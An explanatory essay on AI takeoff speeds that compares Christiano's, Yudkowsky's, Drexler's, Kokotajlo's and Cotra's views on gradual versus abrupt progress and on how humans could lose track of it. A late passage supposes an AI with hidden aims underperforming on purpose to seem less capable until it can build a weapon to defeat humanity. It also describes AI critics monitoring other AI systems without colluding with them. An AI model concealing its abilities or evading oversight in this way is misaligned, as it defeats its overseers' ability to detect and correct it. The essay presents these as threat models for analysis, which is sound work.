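# Slow takeoff scenarios: what they predict about gradual AI progress and where human understanding of it ends

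## What AI takeoff means and how its speed is measured

AI takeoff is the period in which AI advances from roughly human-level ability, or from having a large effect on the economy, to ability far beyond any person's. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems transform the world before the most powerful ones exist. In a fast takeoff, the weaker systems change little, and the step to overwhelming ability takes months, days or less. The speed of takeoff largely determines how much warning people get and whether a company or country with a small lead can turn it into an enormous one.

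The takeoff period begins with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and ends with superintelligence. AGI is a system that can do about the full range of human intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI much better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Neither has a sharp threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions that forecasters use for AGI or something near it. They range from AI that can carry out most professions as well as a typical person to AI that matches the best professionals at virtually every mental task. People who call a fairly modest system AGI place the start of takeoff earlier, and so expect it to last longer. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) thinks this is common among people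 who expect AGI within a year or two.

### The intelligence explosion

The usual reason for expecting AI to far surpass human ability comes from the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better machine than people can, the new machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

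The argument gives a direction but no speed. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, a machine could go on improving itself for a very long time without anything one would call an explosion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this explicit in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, with a simple equation:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort put into making an AI system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom expected effort to rise once AI reached human level, first because the results would attract money and attention, and then because the AI itself would do most of the work. He called the point where the AI starts doing most of the work "crossover". He also thought recalcitrance would probably hold steady or fall, and concluded that the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence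 would likely take years at most, though he did not rule out a longer one.

Before crossover, the loop is weaker than it may seem. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% quicker to use. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next round of improvements arrives 1.0005 times as fast. Two of the reasons Bostrom gave for why an AI project might leave this stage quickly were that a human-level AI could read the whole internet and that its owners could buy it more hardware. One commenter on the summary objected that developers would surely have used both already on the way to human level. The objection has held up well, since language models learn from the internet's text long before they are good at much. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that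 models will have used up the good public text between 2026 and 2032. This removes a source of sudden jumps but doesn't affect the loop itself.

### Clock time, world output and years of progress

Bostrom measured takeoff by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, by which he meant intelligence vastly greater than that of all living people combined. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. He cared about this time because governments need a lot of it to react, and engineers need it to test each system before they build a stronger one. Many people who now predict a slow takeoff have a few years in mind, which Bostrom would have called moderate, and this difference alone causes a fair amount of misunderstanding.

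The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures takeoff by world output, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. He calls takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. This measure is useful because economists already track output and nobody has to agree on what counts as AGI. But output can lag far behind the technology. If AI drives 1% of the economy, doubling that part adds 1% to the total, which is easy to miss. Once AI drives half the economy, the same doubling adds 50%. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes this case, in which AI develops gradually but output still jumps. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo calls economic growth overrated as a yardstick. His main worry is that people could lose their last chance to change course before growth speeds up at all.

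One response is to separate how quickly AI's abilities improve from how quickly its effect on the world grows, as the slide deck *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* does. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy measures only the first, as the time from AI that could readily do 20% of mental work to AI that could do all of it.

Cotra, by contrast, looks only at AI's effects, and specifically at its effects on technology instead of output. She considers the fields that make physical things: computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robotics and spacecraft. Their average pace over roughly the last twenty years counts as one year of progress per calendar year. She then supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists in these fields, and asks how many years of progress, at the old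 pace, the fields will make in each calendar year after that.

In Cotra's picture of a fast takeoff, AI takes over AI research completely, each improvement speeds up the next, and AI of almost unimaginable ability exists within months. Physical technology hardly changes during this period because the progress is all in software. Then, within months, weeks or even days, the AI produces things that people would have needed centuries to invent, such as molecular nanotechnology or spacecraft that travel at close to the speed of light.

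Cotra's slow picture has a feedback loop too, but the loop cannot close until machines also do the physical work behind AI, such as making the chips. This takes longer, and people would see the change in the physical world before any AI could fully replace a scientist. Even in this picture, the world goes from automated science to something out of science fiction in a matter of years.

Some people expect no takeoff. They think AI will make research somewhat quicker, or merely keep it from slowing down, and that growth in the richest economies will stay near 2% a year or rise by perhaps half a percentage point. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt that AI could drive humanity extinct believe something like this, even when they expect AGI very soon. If she is right, the two camps agree about when AGI will arrive but disagree about what happens next. People who expect centuries of progress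 in a few months have to take seriously that a six-month lead in AI could mean a centuries-long lead in weapons, a possibility that people who expect 2.5% growth have no reason to consider.

Cotra fixed the start at 2028 so that the pictures would be comparable. She notes that people who expect a slower takeoff usually also expect it to start later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, give an estimate that fits on Cotra's scale. They expect AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, which is more than ten years of progress per calendar year. They reason that the world's research effort now grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort AI systems can supply grows about 25-fold a year. Once the AI part rivals the human part, the total starts to grow at something like the AI rate. They expect large gains in mathematics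 and computer science, but much smaller ones in drug development or particle physics, where researchers have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. A single figure can hide these differences, since an average of ten could combine fifty in one field with two in another. Statistics offices also don't measure a field's progress in years. Cotra's yardstick is probably the best of the three for picturing what a takeoff would be like for people outside the AI companies, and the hardest to measure.

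### Speed, smoothness and concentration

A "slow" takeoff can mean three separate things: that it takes a long time, that it has no sudden jumps, or that no single project gets far ahead of the rest.

Progress is smooth, or continuous, if it has no large jumps. The researcher Katja Grace measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same improvement. Continuous progress can still be very quick. Suppose the longest job an AI system can finish starts at one hour and doubles every month. The growth rate never changes, but after a year the system can finish jobs of 4,096 hours, about two years of full-time work for one person. Cotra says that in her own fast scenario, a graph of the AI's mental abilities would rise quickly but smoothly, and only the graph of physical technology would show a leap.

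What counts as a jump also depends on how far back one looks. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the term's uses, notes that technology advanced much faster between 1800 and 1900 than in the century before. A careful forecaster in 1800 who extended the previous century's trend would have been badly wrong. By that standard, the industrial revolution was discontinuous even though it took generations.

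Concentration refers to how many groups control the most capable AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about AI as a danger to humanity, pictured a single system that improves until the rest of the world can no longer control it. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed and expected many projects to advance at roughly the same pace. People often associate Hanson with slow takeoff for that reason, but he has argued that machine intelligence could make the economy double in a matter of months, which would be an extremely fast takeoff spread across the whole economy.

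### The quarrel over the name

Several writers think "slow takeoff" is a bad name. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, observes that when the usual graphs of slow and fast takeoff are overlaid, the slow line is higher at every point. In the slow scenario, AI has already been changing the world for years by the time the fast takeoff would begin. Raemon (2024), in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, suspects that the gradual path also reaches its end sooner, because people use each generation of AI to help build the next, which they don't do seriously on the abrupt path until near the end. Raemon holds this view only weakly, but is quite sure that policymakers who hear "slow" will think they have plenty of time, and prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard".

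In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's earlier claim that a slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact, sooner. He found this disingenuous because people who expect a slow takeoff have usually expected the large impact to come later, counting from today.

Both can be right because they hold different dates fixed. For any given date when superintelligence arrives, a gradual path means more change beforehand. But counting from today, people who believe in a gradual path have mostly named a later year for when the world will look transformed. One reader of Raemon's post defended the old name, arguing that "fast" describes how steep a curve is, whenever it starts. The name has stuck, and it is safest to read it as a claim about order, namely that weaker systems transform the world before the strongest ones exist.

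### Explaining, checking, foreseeing and keeping up

Good thought his theory of the brain would partly explain how the first ultraintelligent machine behaved. He wrote of the later ones, which machines would design, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Being unable to explain a machine is one way for people to lose track of it. There are at least three other ways, and in ordinary life one can happen without the others.

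Explaining a result means saying how it came about. A driver might follow a navigation app off the motorway and through a village without knowing why the app suggested that route. The driver can still find out whether the route was good by comparing arrival times with a friend who stayed on the motorway.

Checking a result means being able to tell whether it is right. A shopkeeper who reads no Finnish cannot check a Finnish translation of a contract, even if the translator explains each choice. Often checking is possible but takes a lot of work. Language models wrote most of the review by Sarma and colleagues, and the drafts contained wrong dates, misattributed quotations and references to papers that did not exist. Each coauthor then went through every reference in the manuscript.

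Foreseeing means knowing in outline what a system will do. A family that hires a builder does not know where every pipe will run but expects a kitchen at the end. Most everyday trust in experts is like this. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge thought people would lose even this foresight once AI surpassed them. He wrote of an "opaque wall across the future" in *Technological Singularity* (1993).

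People can understand every new development and still fall behind if the developments come too quickly, like someone who reads six hundred easy messages in a group chat and finds that the others have already settled the plan and left. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the technological change of 1925 to 2025 happening to people who were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Those people would have made many bad decisions. If history had run at ten times its actual speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. The *International AI Safety Report* has already had a milder version of this problem. It was meant to be annual, but it came out in January 2025 and needed two updates before the end of that year.

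AI work is fully human-comprehensible when people can do all four of these things, and there is no particular reason to expect them to lose all four at once. A slower takeoff helps most with keeping up. It also gives people more time to build ways of checking, but even a thirty-year takeoff could end with machines that nobody can explain. For each scenario and model in the sections ahead, the question is which of these four abilities people lose, and when.

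## Christiano's 2018 scenario: weaker AI transforms the economy first

Christiano proposed his output test in the February 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He thought the disagreement about takeoff was mostly about what would happen before anyone built powerful AGI. People who expected a fast takeoff planned for a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody was about to gain an overwhelming advantage. Christiano expected weaker AI to have changed almost everything by then.

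### The basic argument

Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build than the full version, so someone will have very powerful AI before anyone has incredibly powerful AI. He adds that the worse AI would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military strength. If both claims hold, AI that could make the economy grow by perhaps 50% a year will come before AI that could make it grow by 100% a year. Christiano guessed that years would separate the two, rather than months or decades, so the most powerful systems would arrive in a world already in upheaval from weaker AI.

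Few people dispute that worse versions come first. The claim that they have nearly the same effect is much easier to attack, and Christiano himself named the biggest exception, nuclear weapons. A lump of uranium slightly too small to sustain a chain reaction causes no nuclear explosion. He said he would be pretty persuaded by arguments for a jump in AI if they were anywhere near as strong as those for a jump in explosives, but he hadn't found any that were. AI Impacts, a research project that collects historical evidence about technological change, takes a similar view. Its page *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* describes the base rate of large jumps across all technologies as extremely low and finds no convincing reason to expect more of them from AI, though it treats the question as open.

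Christiano expects AI to follow the usual pattern because so many people will be trying to make it useful. He thinks progress is jumpy in neglected fields but smooth in crowded ones, where somebody has already found most of the easy gains. In 2021 he estimated that the world spent roughly $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to be more like trillions by the time AI was about to transform the world. He applies the same reasoning to the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, on which Yudkowsky relies heavily. Evolution did not select chimpanzees for being good at technology, he argues, whereas companies will try to make every generation of AI as useful as they can.

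### Arguments for a sudden jump

Much of *Takeoff speeds* deals with reasons why the intermediate systems might be missing or too weak to matter. One is that general intelligence might depend on a single undiscovered insight, which would put the group that finds it far ahead of everyone else. Christiano replies that technologies rarely develop this way and that earlier AI applications depended relatively little on key insights. He also thinks new approaches usually start out worse than the ones they replace. In a large field, people notice a promising approach and put money into it while it is still behind, as they did with solar power and digital computers, so forecasters have a lot of data before the new approach takes the lead.

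Christiano expects the first universal AI systems, those that can go on learning by themselves until they reach any level of ability, to be fairly weak. He reasons that designers choose what to work on, so if universality is so valuable, they will develop it early, even if the system is slow or expensive. People who picture early AI as a person with a handicap that shrinks each year expect a leap when it becomes universal, but Christiano thinks this picture is wrong because it leaves out designers' choices. When he and Yudkowsky discussed the essay, Yudkowsky found his argument plausible but didn't think it showed that a weak universal system would take years to become a dangerous one.

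AGI might also spread through the economy much faster than earlier software. A company can spend a year fitting a new computer system into its work, but a system as flexible as a person could start almost immediately. Christiano agreed that powerful AI would be quick to deploy. He expected weaker AI to take longer than that but less time than earlier software, so adoption would speed up as AI improved.

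Christiano makes the same argument about self-improvement, saying that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before AI that is great at it. In the 2021 discussion he described a point at which people and AI together do AI research twice as fast as people would alone. It might take another six months for AI to double the pace again, then three months, and so on. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into a single year. Christiano's slow takeoff therefore includes an intelligence explosion, but one that follows a period of more gradual acceleration.

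A related worry is that human labour will remain a bottleneck until AI replaces it completely. Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, explains Christiano's likely reply by treating research as a joint product of human and AI labour. As AI improves, each breakthrough needs fewer hours of human work. Before it needs none, it will need perhaps a thousandth of an hour, so removing the remaining human work makes little difference. Christiano does think a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI for AI research, or are unable to, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then suddenly start.

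The last argument for a fast takeoff is that a developer might finish a single huge training run and suddenly own a system far more capable than anything in use. Christiano replied that if someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth raising half that sum to train one that could merely transform it, because the owner would collect six months of enormous profits.

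These answers make a good case that intermediate systems will exist, but not for how long the intermediate stage will last. Christiano bases his estimate of that on a trend. He expects AI in each field to improve at a fairly steady pace until its output is comparable to people's. He estimates that AI would then take about a year to become twice as impactful, whereas a very fast takeoff would require this to happen in weeks. His estimate depends on the assumption that AI passes human level at roughly the speed at which it approached it.

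### The doubling test

A takeoff counts as slow only if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling begins. By the same reasoning, Christiano expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling.

At a constant growth rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years. World output now grows by around 3% a year, so it doubles in about 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. In the eight-year and two-year version, the rates are 9% and 41%.

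The table follows two imaginary worlds for six years. Both start with an output of 100.

| Year | Gradual path: growth | Gradual path: output | Abrupt path: growth | Abrupt path: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 103 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 6% | 109 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 12% | 122 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 24% | 152 | 3% | 113 |
| 5 | 48% | 224 | 30% | 146 |
| 6 | 100% | 449 | 300% | 585 |

On the gradual path, year six is the first year in which output doubles. Over the four years before that, output grows from 103 to 224, a factor of 2.18, so this world passes the test. On the abrupt path, output grows from 103 to only 146 over the same four years, a factor of 1.42, and then quadruples. This world fails the test, even though one of those years had 30% growth, which would have astonished people at the time.

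Even on the gradual path, the growth rate roughly doubles every year. If it quadrupled instead, from 3% to 12%, 48% and 192%, output would grow by a factor of only 1.76 over the four years before the last, and that world would also fail Christiano's test.

Christiano later applied the test to AI in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so that world output is what people produce plus what AI produces, and suppose AI's output triples every year. World output first doubles within a year when AI goes from producing as much as people to producing three times as much. If people produce one unit, the total then rises from two units to four. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced about 1% as much as people, so the total was barely above one unit. The rise from one unit to two over those four years, plus ordinary growth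 in human output, is just enough to pass the test. If AI's output grew tenfold each year, the one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, and output growth would fail the test by a wide margin.

When he wrote this reply, Christiano thought AI's economic output was already more than tripling each year, but he expected several things to slow that growth. People and AI produce more together than the sum of what each could produce alone, which raises output early. Researchers also need computers and large experiments, so doubling research labour does not double research. However, AI may do most of its work in AI research. If half of all AI labour went into improving AI, progress would start to speed up noticeably once AI was equivalent to millions of workers, long before billions.

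Christiano had put the chance of failing the test at 30% when he wrote the essay, and had since raised it to 40–50%. Most of this probability was on worlds that would narrowly fail, and he gave less than 10% to the really abrupt scenarios. The person best known for predicting a slow takeoff thus gave close to even odds on his own test, which suggests that the margin by which the world passes or fails is more informative than the result alone.

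Christiano's threshold is also less extreme by historical standards than he intended. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applies the same rule to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. Output doubled in the 1,000 years from 4000 to 3000 BC without first having doubled over a 4,000-year period. It probably also broke the rule between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of farming. It has not broken the rule since, even during the industrial revolution. Christiano accepted that he was wrong to think the threshold was unprecedented, though he suspects that better data would make the ancient accelerations look smoother.

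### The AI systems in between

Christiano wrote much more about growth than about the machines that would cause it. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes those machines more fully. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that researchers had wrongly assumed advanced AI would be a single mind with its own goals. He proposed thinking of AI as services instead, and focusing on the tasks that systems perform, such as translating a document, designing a part or checking code.

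*The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of slides for a workshop that January, reduces the argument to a few steps. AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks, and AI can automate tasks. Automating these tasks makes AI technology improve faster, which makes it easier to automate more of them.

AI services could help improve one another without any system rewriting itself. For example, a company might have four services, one each to produce training data, propose new model designs, run tests and look for faults in the results. Engineers use all four to build next year's versions, which do the job better. Each improvement helps produce the next, but this happens in the company as a whole, and people can inspect what passes from one service to the next. Once the company has a service that develops new services, it can respond to an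 unfamiliar task by having a system built for it. Drexler regards this ability as general intelligence, even if no single system in the company has it.

Drexler thought self-modifying agents would become easier to build but less worth building, because the world would already have superintelligent-level services for research, design and defence. His argument applies to these agents something close to Christiano's reasoning that other powerful AI systems will already exist by the time a frightening one does.

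The forecast of specialised systems has held up only in part. Four years later, Drexler wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised jobs, but language models had shown how one general system could translate, write code and answer medical questions. He had also come to think that general agents might be easier to build than he had supposed, and that people would probably build them even though they offered little extra value. Christiano's scenario is compatible with this change, because it requires AI that is very useful before it is overwhelming, and one adaptable model could be as useful as many narrow ones.

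### When people fall behind

In Christiano's scenario, everything is already happening "incomprehensibly quickly" by the time AGI appears. Keeping up is the first of the four abilities that people lose because of the takeoff itself, and they lose it before any system is superintelligent.

On the gradual path in the table, year four contains as much growth as seven years at the old 3% rate, year five as much as thirteen, and year six as much as twenty-three. If a parliament began drafting a law at the start of year five and passed it two years later, the economy would be three times as large as when drafting began. Someone with a free week to study any one new product might still be able to understand it. Christiano thought a slow takeoff would give researchers time to try different approaches to safety and policymakers time to respond. But he thought they would have only a few years, and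 that people could easily fail to use them well without preparing in advance.

From the start, people can't explain these systems well. Deep learning produces a system's abilities through training instead of explicit programming, and Drexler describes its methods as opaque, perhaps permanently. He thinks people can still limit what an opaque system can do by controlling the information and resources it receives. For example, they may not know how a translation service works, but they can make sure that it receives only the text and returns only a translation.

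Drexler separates taking part in research from guiding and monitoring it, which people could keep doing for longer. They would not have to approve every step of fast AI research to choose its aims and examine its results, and they could set other AI systems to compete at finding faults. He is more cautious about applications that act directly on the world. The scheme also depends on the critics not colluding with the systems they criticise. Drexler thinks developers can prevent this by giving the systems different knowledge and roles, and no memory of earlier encounters.

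Christiano is most optimistic about foresight. If performance follows trends, people can estimate, years ahead, when AI will overtake them at a given kind of work. But they could forecast that AI will soon outperform chemists without knowing which chemicals it will invent or who will want them.

### Output as a gauge

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo worries that people could lose control before growth speeds up, because the AI abilities that cause this loss may differ from those that make the economy grow, and may take effect sooner. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is useless for replacing ordinary workers, but it could be worth the price to a political faction. Designing and testing new robots and building the factories to make them takes years, longer than a coup would take. Rival governments might also keep their best systems secret,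 so that few of the benefits reach the market.

Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet world output was still roughly on its ancient trend. Growth did not pick up much until about 1850. Anyone watching output alone would have noticed the change only well over a century after it had become very hard to reverse. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such analogies, and Christiano objected to this one. Still, the example shows that control over much of the world can change hands before growth accelerates.

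The test can mislead in both directions. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI improves gradually, many companies compete and the public is thoroughly alarmed, but new products take several years to spread. By then, far more powerful AI exists, and growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%, so the takeoff counts as fast under the test. In another, a government takes over the country's main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon outmanoeuvres everyone who might have stopped it, but it is too expensive to transform the economy quickly. This takeoff counts as slow because output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one.

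In a comment on Kokotajlo's post, Matthew Barnett cites research which found that technologies such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer can reduce output at first, while companies reorganise around them. Christiano replied to Kokotajlo that AI products will have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies will have months or years to deploy each generation before a substantially better one exists. This seems plausible for software, but less so for hospitals or housebuilding.

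The way statisticians add up output creates a further problem. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI can make cheaper and half on goods that it can't. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, a basket that used to cost $100 costs $55. If it becomes ten thousand times cheaper, the basket still costs slightly more than $50. By this measure, output rises by 82% in the first case and by just under 100% in the second, although the second technology is a thousand times better. National accounts usually weight each product by its current share of spending, and a new product starts with a share close to zero, so some of the most dramatic improvements may hardly count. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell argues that technology could in principle advance many orders of magnitude faster with little change in measured growth.

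Apart from any problem of measurement, output may also rise slowly because some tasks hold back others. The economists Jones and Tonetti model production as a set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another, so the slowest tasks limit the rest. Even when machines do most of the tasks, growth accelerates very slowly. Software is about 2% of the American economy, and on this model an infinite supply of it would make people only about 2% richer. Jones (2026) adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the dangers may arrive sooner than the gains. Large gains require machines to take over the vast majority of the tasks that hold back the rest, while someone with an AI that is superhuman only at software could do great damage by breaking into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Jones thus uses a growth model to reach a conclusion close to Kokotajlo's.

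Kokotajlo would rather call a takeoff slow to the extent that smaller failures precede catastrophic ones, AI systems differ from one another, people are alarmed, several projects are near the frontier, and the world has already become strange. These conditions are closer to what people want to know, but he admits they lack precise criteria, so honest observers could disagree for years about whether the world had become strange enough.

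Christiano's test gives both sides a number to argue about. Unlike a list of AI abilities, it also captures whether weaker AI was used widely enough and for long enough to change how most of the economy works before the fastest growth began. In a world that passed, people would have lived through several years of growth at around 19% or more, which nobody could overlook. The test's weakness is that people could be sure of a fail only once output was already doubling within a year. They would learn of a pass earlier, as soon as the four-year doubling was complete, possibly well before growth peaked.

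## Yudkowsky's objection: smooth technical progress can have abrupt effects

Yudkowsky agrees with Christiano that a slightly worse AI will exist before an overwhelmingly powerful one, but he doesn't think the worse AI has to matter much. In September 2021 he wrote a running commentary on *Takeoff speeds*, and then he and Christiano had a long chat in which they tried to work out where they disagreed. Yudkowsky mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, with no years of 20% or 30% growth in between.

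The argument goes back to blog posts from late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*. Hanson compared AI with industry, the work of many inventors, while Yudkowsky defended the idea of a single AI that improves itself very quickly, or goes "foom". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to get away from competing analogies by asking how much extra intelligence an AI gains when it uses its intelligence to improve itself. If the gains shrink fast enough, the process fizzles out, and a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one. If the gains are just large enough to sustain themselves, growth speeds up gradually across the economy, which is roughly the view he attributed to Hanson. If the gains are large and come quickly, they produce an intelligence explosion.

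### Most of the ingredients, little of the effect

Christiano's argument depends on ability growing smoothly as technology improves, and on effects growing smoothly as ability does. Yudkowsky thinks either can jump. An AI built on nineteen of the twenty necessary insights may have much less than 95% of the final system's ability, and an AI with 95% of the ability may have almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers' earlier prototypes were not aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, added little to existing AI technology but played much better than the trend in Go programs suggested.

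Christiano thought AlphaGo showed what happens when a problem passes from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He didn't expect anyone to repeat this with AI as a whole once the industry had spent trillions of dollars on it. He also argued more generally that if some AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier there would have been one that could do it in a month, and that AI would have taken off first. This is a good argument if the ability to improve oneself comes in degrees, which is part of what he and Yudkowsky disagree about.

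Yudkowsky also thinks important inventions often come from a neglected part of a large field. The world spent far more on transport than on the Wright Flyer, and far more on weapons research than on the first nuclear reactor. Similarly, the AI industry might spend a trillion dollars while one group spends a billion on the approach that matters before anyone else has spent a hundred million on it. Christiano finds this unlikely because he expects whatever makes AI good at general problem solving to also improve what companies already sell.

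Progress can also look smooth because the graph measures the wrong thing. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a dispute about OpenAI's GPT language models, which had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of text prediction. The commenter Gwern objected that nobody could have said in advance which score would make a model useful. Scott Alexander gives the example of an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. A jump from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while a jump from 66 to 200 transforms society.

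Yudkowsky said people could use such trends to predict the jumps only after watching the same thing happen on a few other planets. Christiano called this bogus. He was happy to forecast jobs, revenue or any benchmark, and thought that if Yudkowsky cared about something else, he should name it. Christiano is right that a forecaster needs some measure, but, as Yudkowsky's point implies, people might know the year in which AI will reach a given score without knowing what it will be able to do.

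### Thresholds

Yudkowsky's standard example of a threshold is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite bricks that Enrico Fermi's team started at the University of Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on a number called *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. When *k* is below 1, a single neutron leads to *k* more, then *k*², and so on, for a total of

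1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + … = 1 / (1 − *k*)

The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99, and 1,000 when it is 0.999. When *k* reaches 1, the sum no longer has a limit. Going from 0.999 to 1.001 takes almost no change in how the pile is built, but the reaction then no longer settles down.

Fermi's team pulled a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. Fermi then ordered another twelve inches and said that this time the level would keep rising. With *k* at 1.0006, it doubled every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. That was about fourteen doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase. The increase was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons come out with a delay. Without the delayed neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*, and fourteen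 doublings would have taken less than a second and a half.

Yudkowsky used the pile as a simple starting case and did not claim that AI must behave like uranium. The formula also gives the other side some support. Output rises a hundredfold as *k* goes from 0.9 to 0.999, so a pile that approaches the threshold slowly gives plenty of signs of change. How much time people have to notice them depends on how quickly *k* rises, which the existence of a threshold doesn't determine.

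A different threshold could arise if an AI has aims that its developers would reject. An AI that can hide only 95% of what it is doing would expect to be caught, so it would do nothing wrong. A slightly more capable AI that is confident of hiding everything might act. Yudkowsky thinks these two levels of capability could be hours apart. Alexander gives the example of an AI with an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and that needs to reach 800 to build a weapon that would defeat humanity. Its best plan is to seem less intelligent than it is for a year, while everyone else thinks AI progress has been disappointing.

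This argument assumes that the AI has such aims and accounts for its developers in its plans, and gives no probability for either. But if both are true, past good behaviour is weak evidence of what the AI will do once it expects nobody to notice.

### Regulation

Yudkowsky also expects law and bureaucracy to keep useful AI out of the economy. He pointed out that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining time went on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would change very little. In his view, modern economies reject small improvements and reward only inventions clever enough to get around the rules, as Bitcoin did when earlier forms of digital money were illegal. In one of his examples, a company whose AI ends the world could have used the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but regulators would not have approved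 the car until a few years after the world ended.

Christiano answered that AI could improve factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data centre. He said some governments might block all this, but it was unlikely that every government would. Yudkowsky replied that the whole developed world rejects open borders, so governments can all make the same mistake without coordinating.

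Christiano's list seems the better guide to what a rich country would do if its rivals were building robot factories. But Yudkowsky's objection requires regulation to hold only until AI has gone from useful to overwhelming.

### Self-improvement

Yudkowsky argues that past growth is a poor guide to what an AI could do, because an AI could improve its own mind. People have improved their tools for thousands of years, but they have never been able to read their own source code, copy themselves and run experiments on the copies. Farming, science and computers brought enormous gains, but people could not use those gains to give themselves larger or faster brains. An AI could rewrite its software, or buy or steal time on other computers, without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

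Yudkowsky imagines minds that run a million times as fast as ours. They would get through a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and the period from Socrates' birth to Alan Turing's death in about 21 hours. Computer chips used to double in density roughly every eighteen months, and Yudkowsky asks whether these minds would need another eighteen months for the next doubling. They might still have to wait for experiments and factories, but the old rate depended on how fast the engineers could think.

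Christiano claims that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky replies that the mediocre stage might last a month, or an hour. Christiano asks why AI would overtake people only once it doubles its ability every ten seconds, and not as soon as it can do research about as fast as they can. Yudkowsky answers that he can barely translate "as fast as the humans" into terms that mean anything to him, and asks when exactly human intelligence was as fast as evolution.

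Alexander thinks AI differs from a nuclear pile because neutrons escape or get absorbed, while discoveries don't disappear. He concludes that any AI that can keep improving itself will get there eventually. How long this takes depends on whether discoveries slow down because the easy ones have gone, or speed up because the AI is now smarter. Alexander also doubts that an AI must be able to do all of AI research before it can do most of it, since interns do much of the work in some laboratories while a professor solves the hardest problems. Neither I. J. Good's argument nor this one establishes how fast AI would improve, and finding out would require measuring how hard each improvement is to find.

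### Chimpanzees and humans

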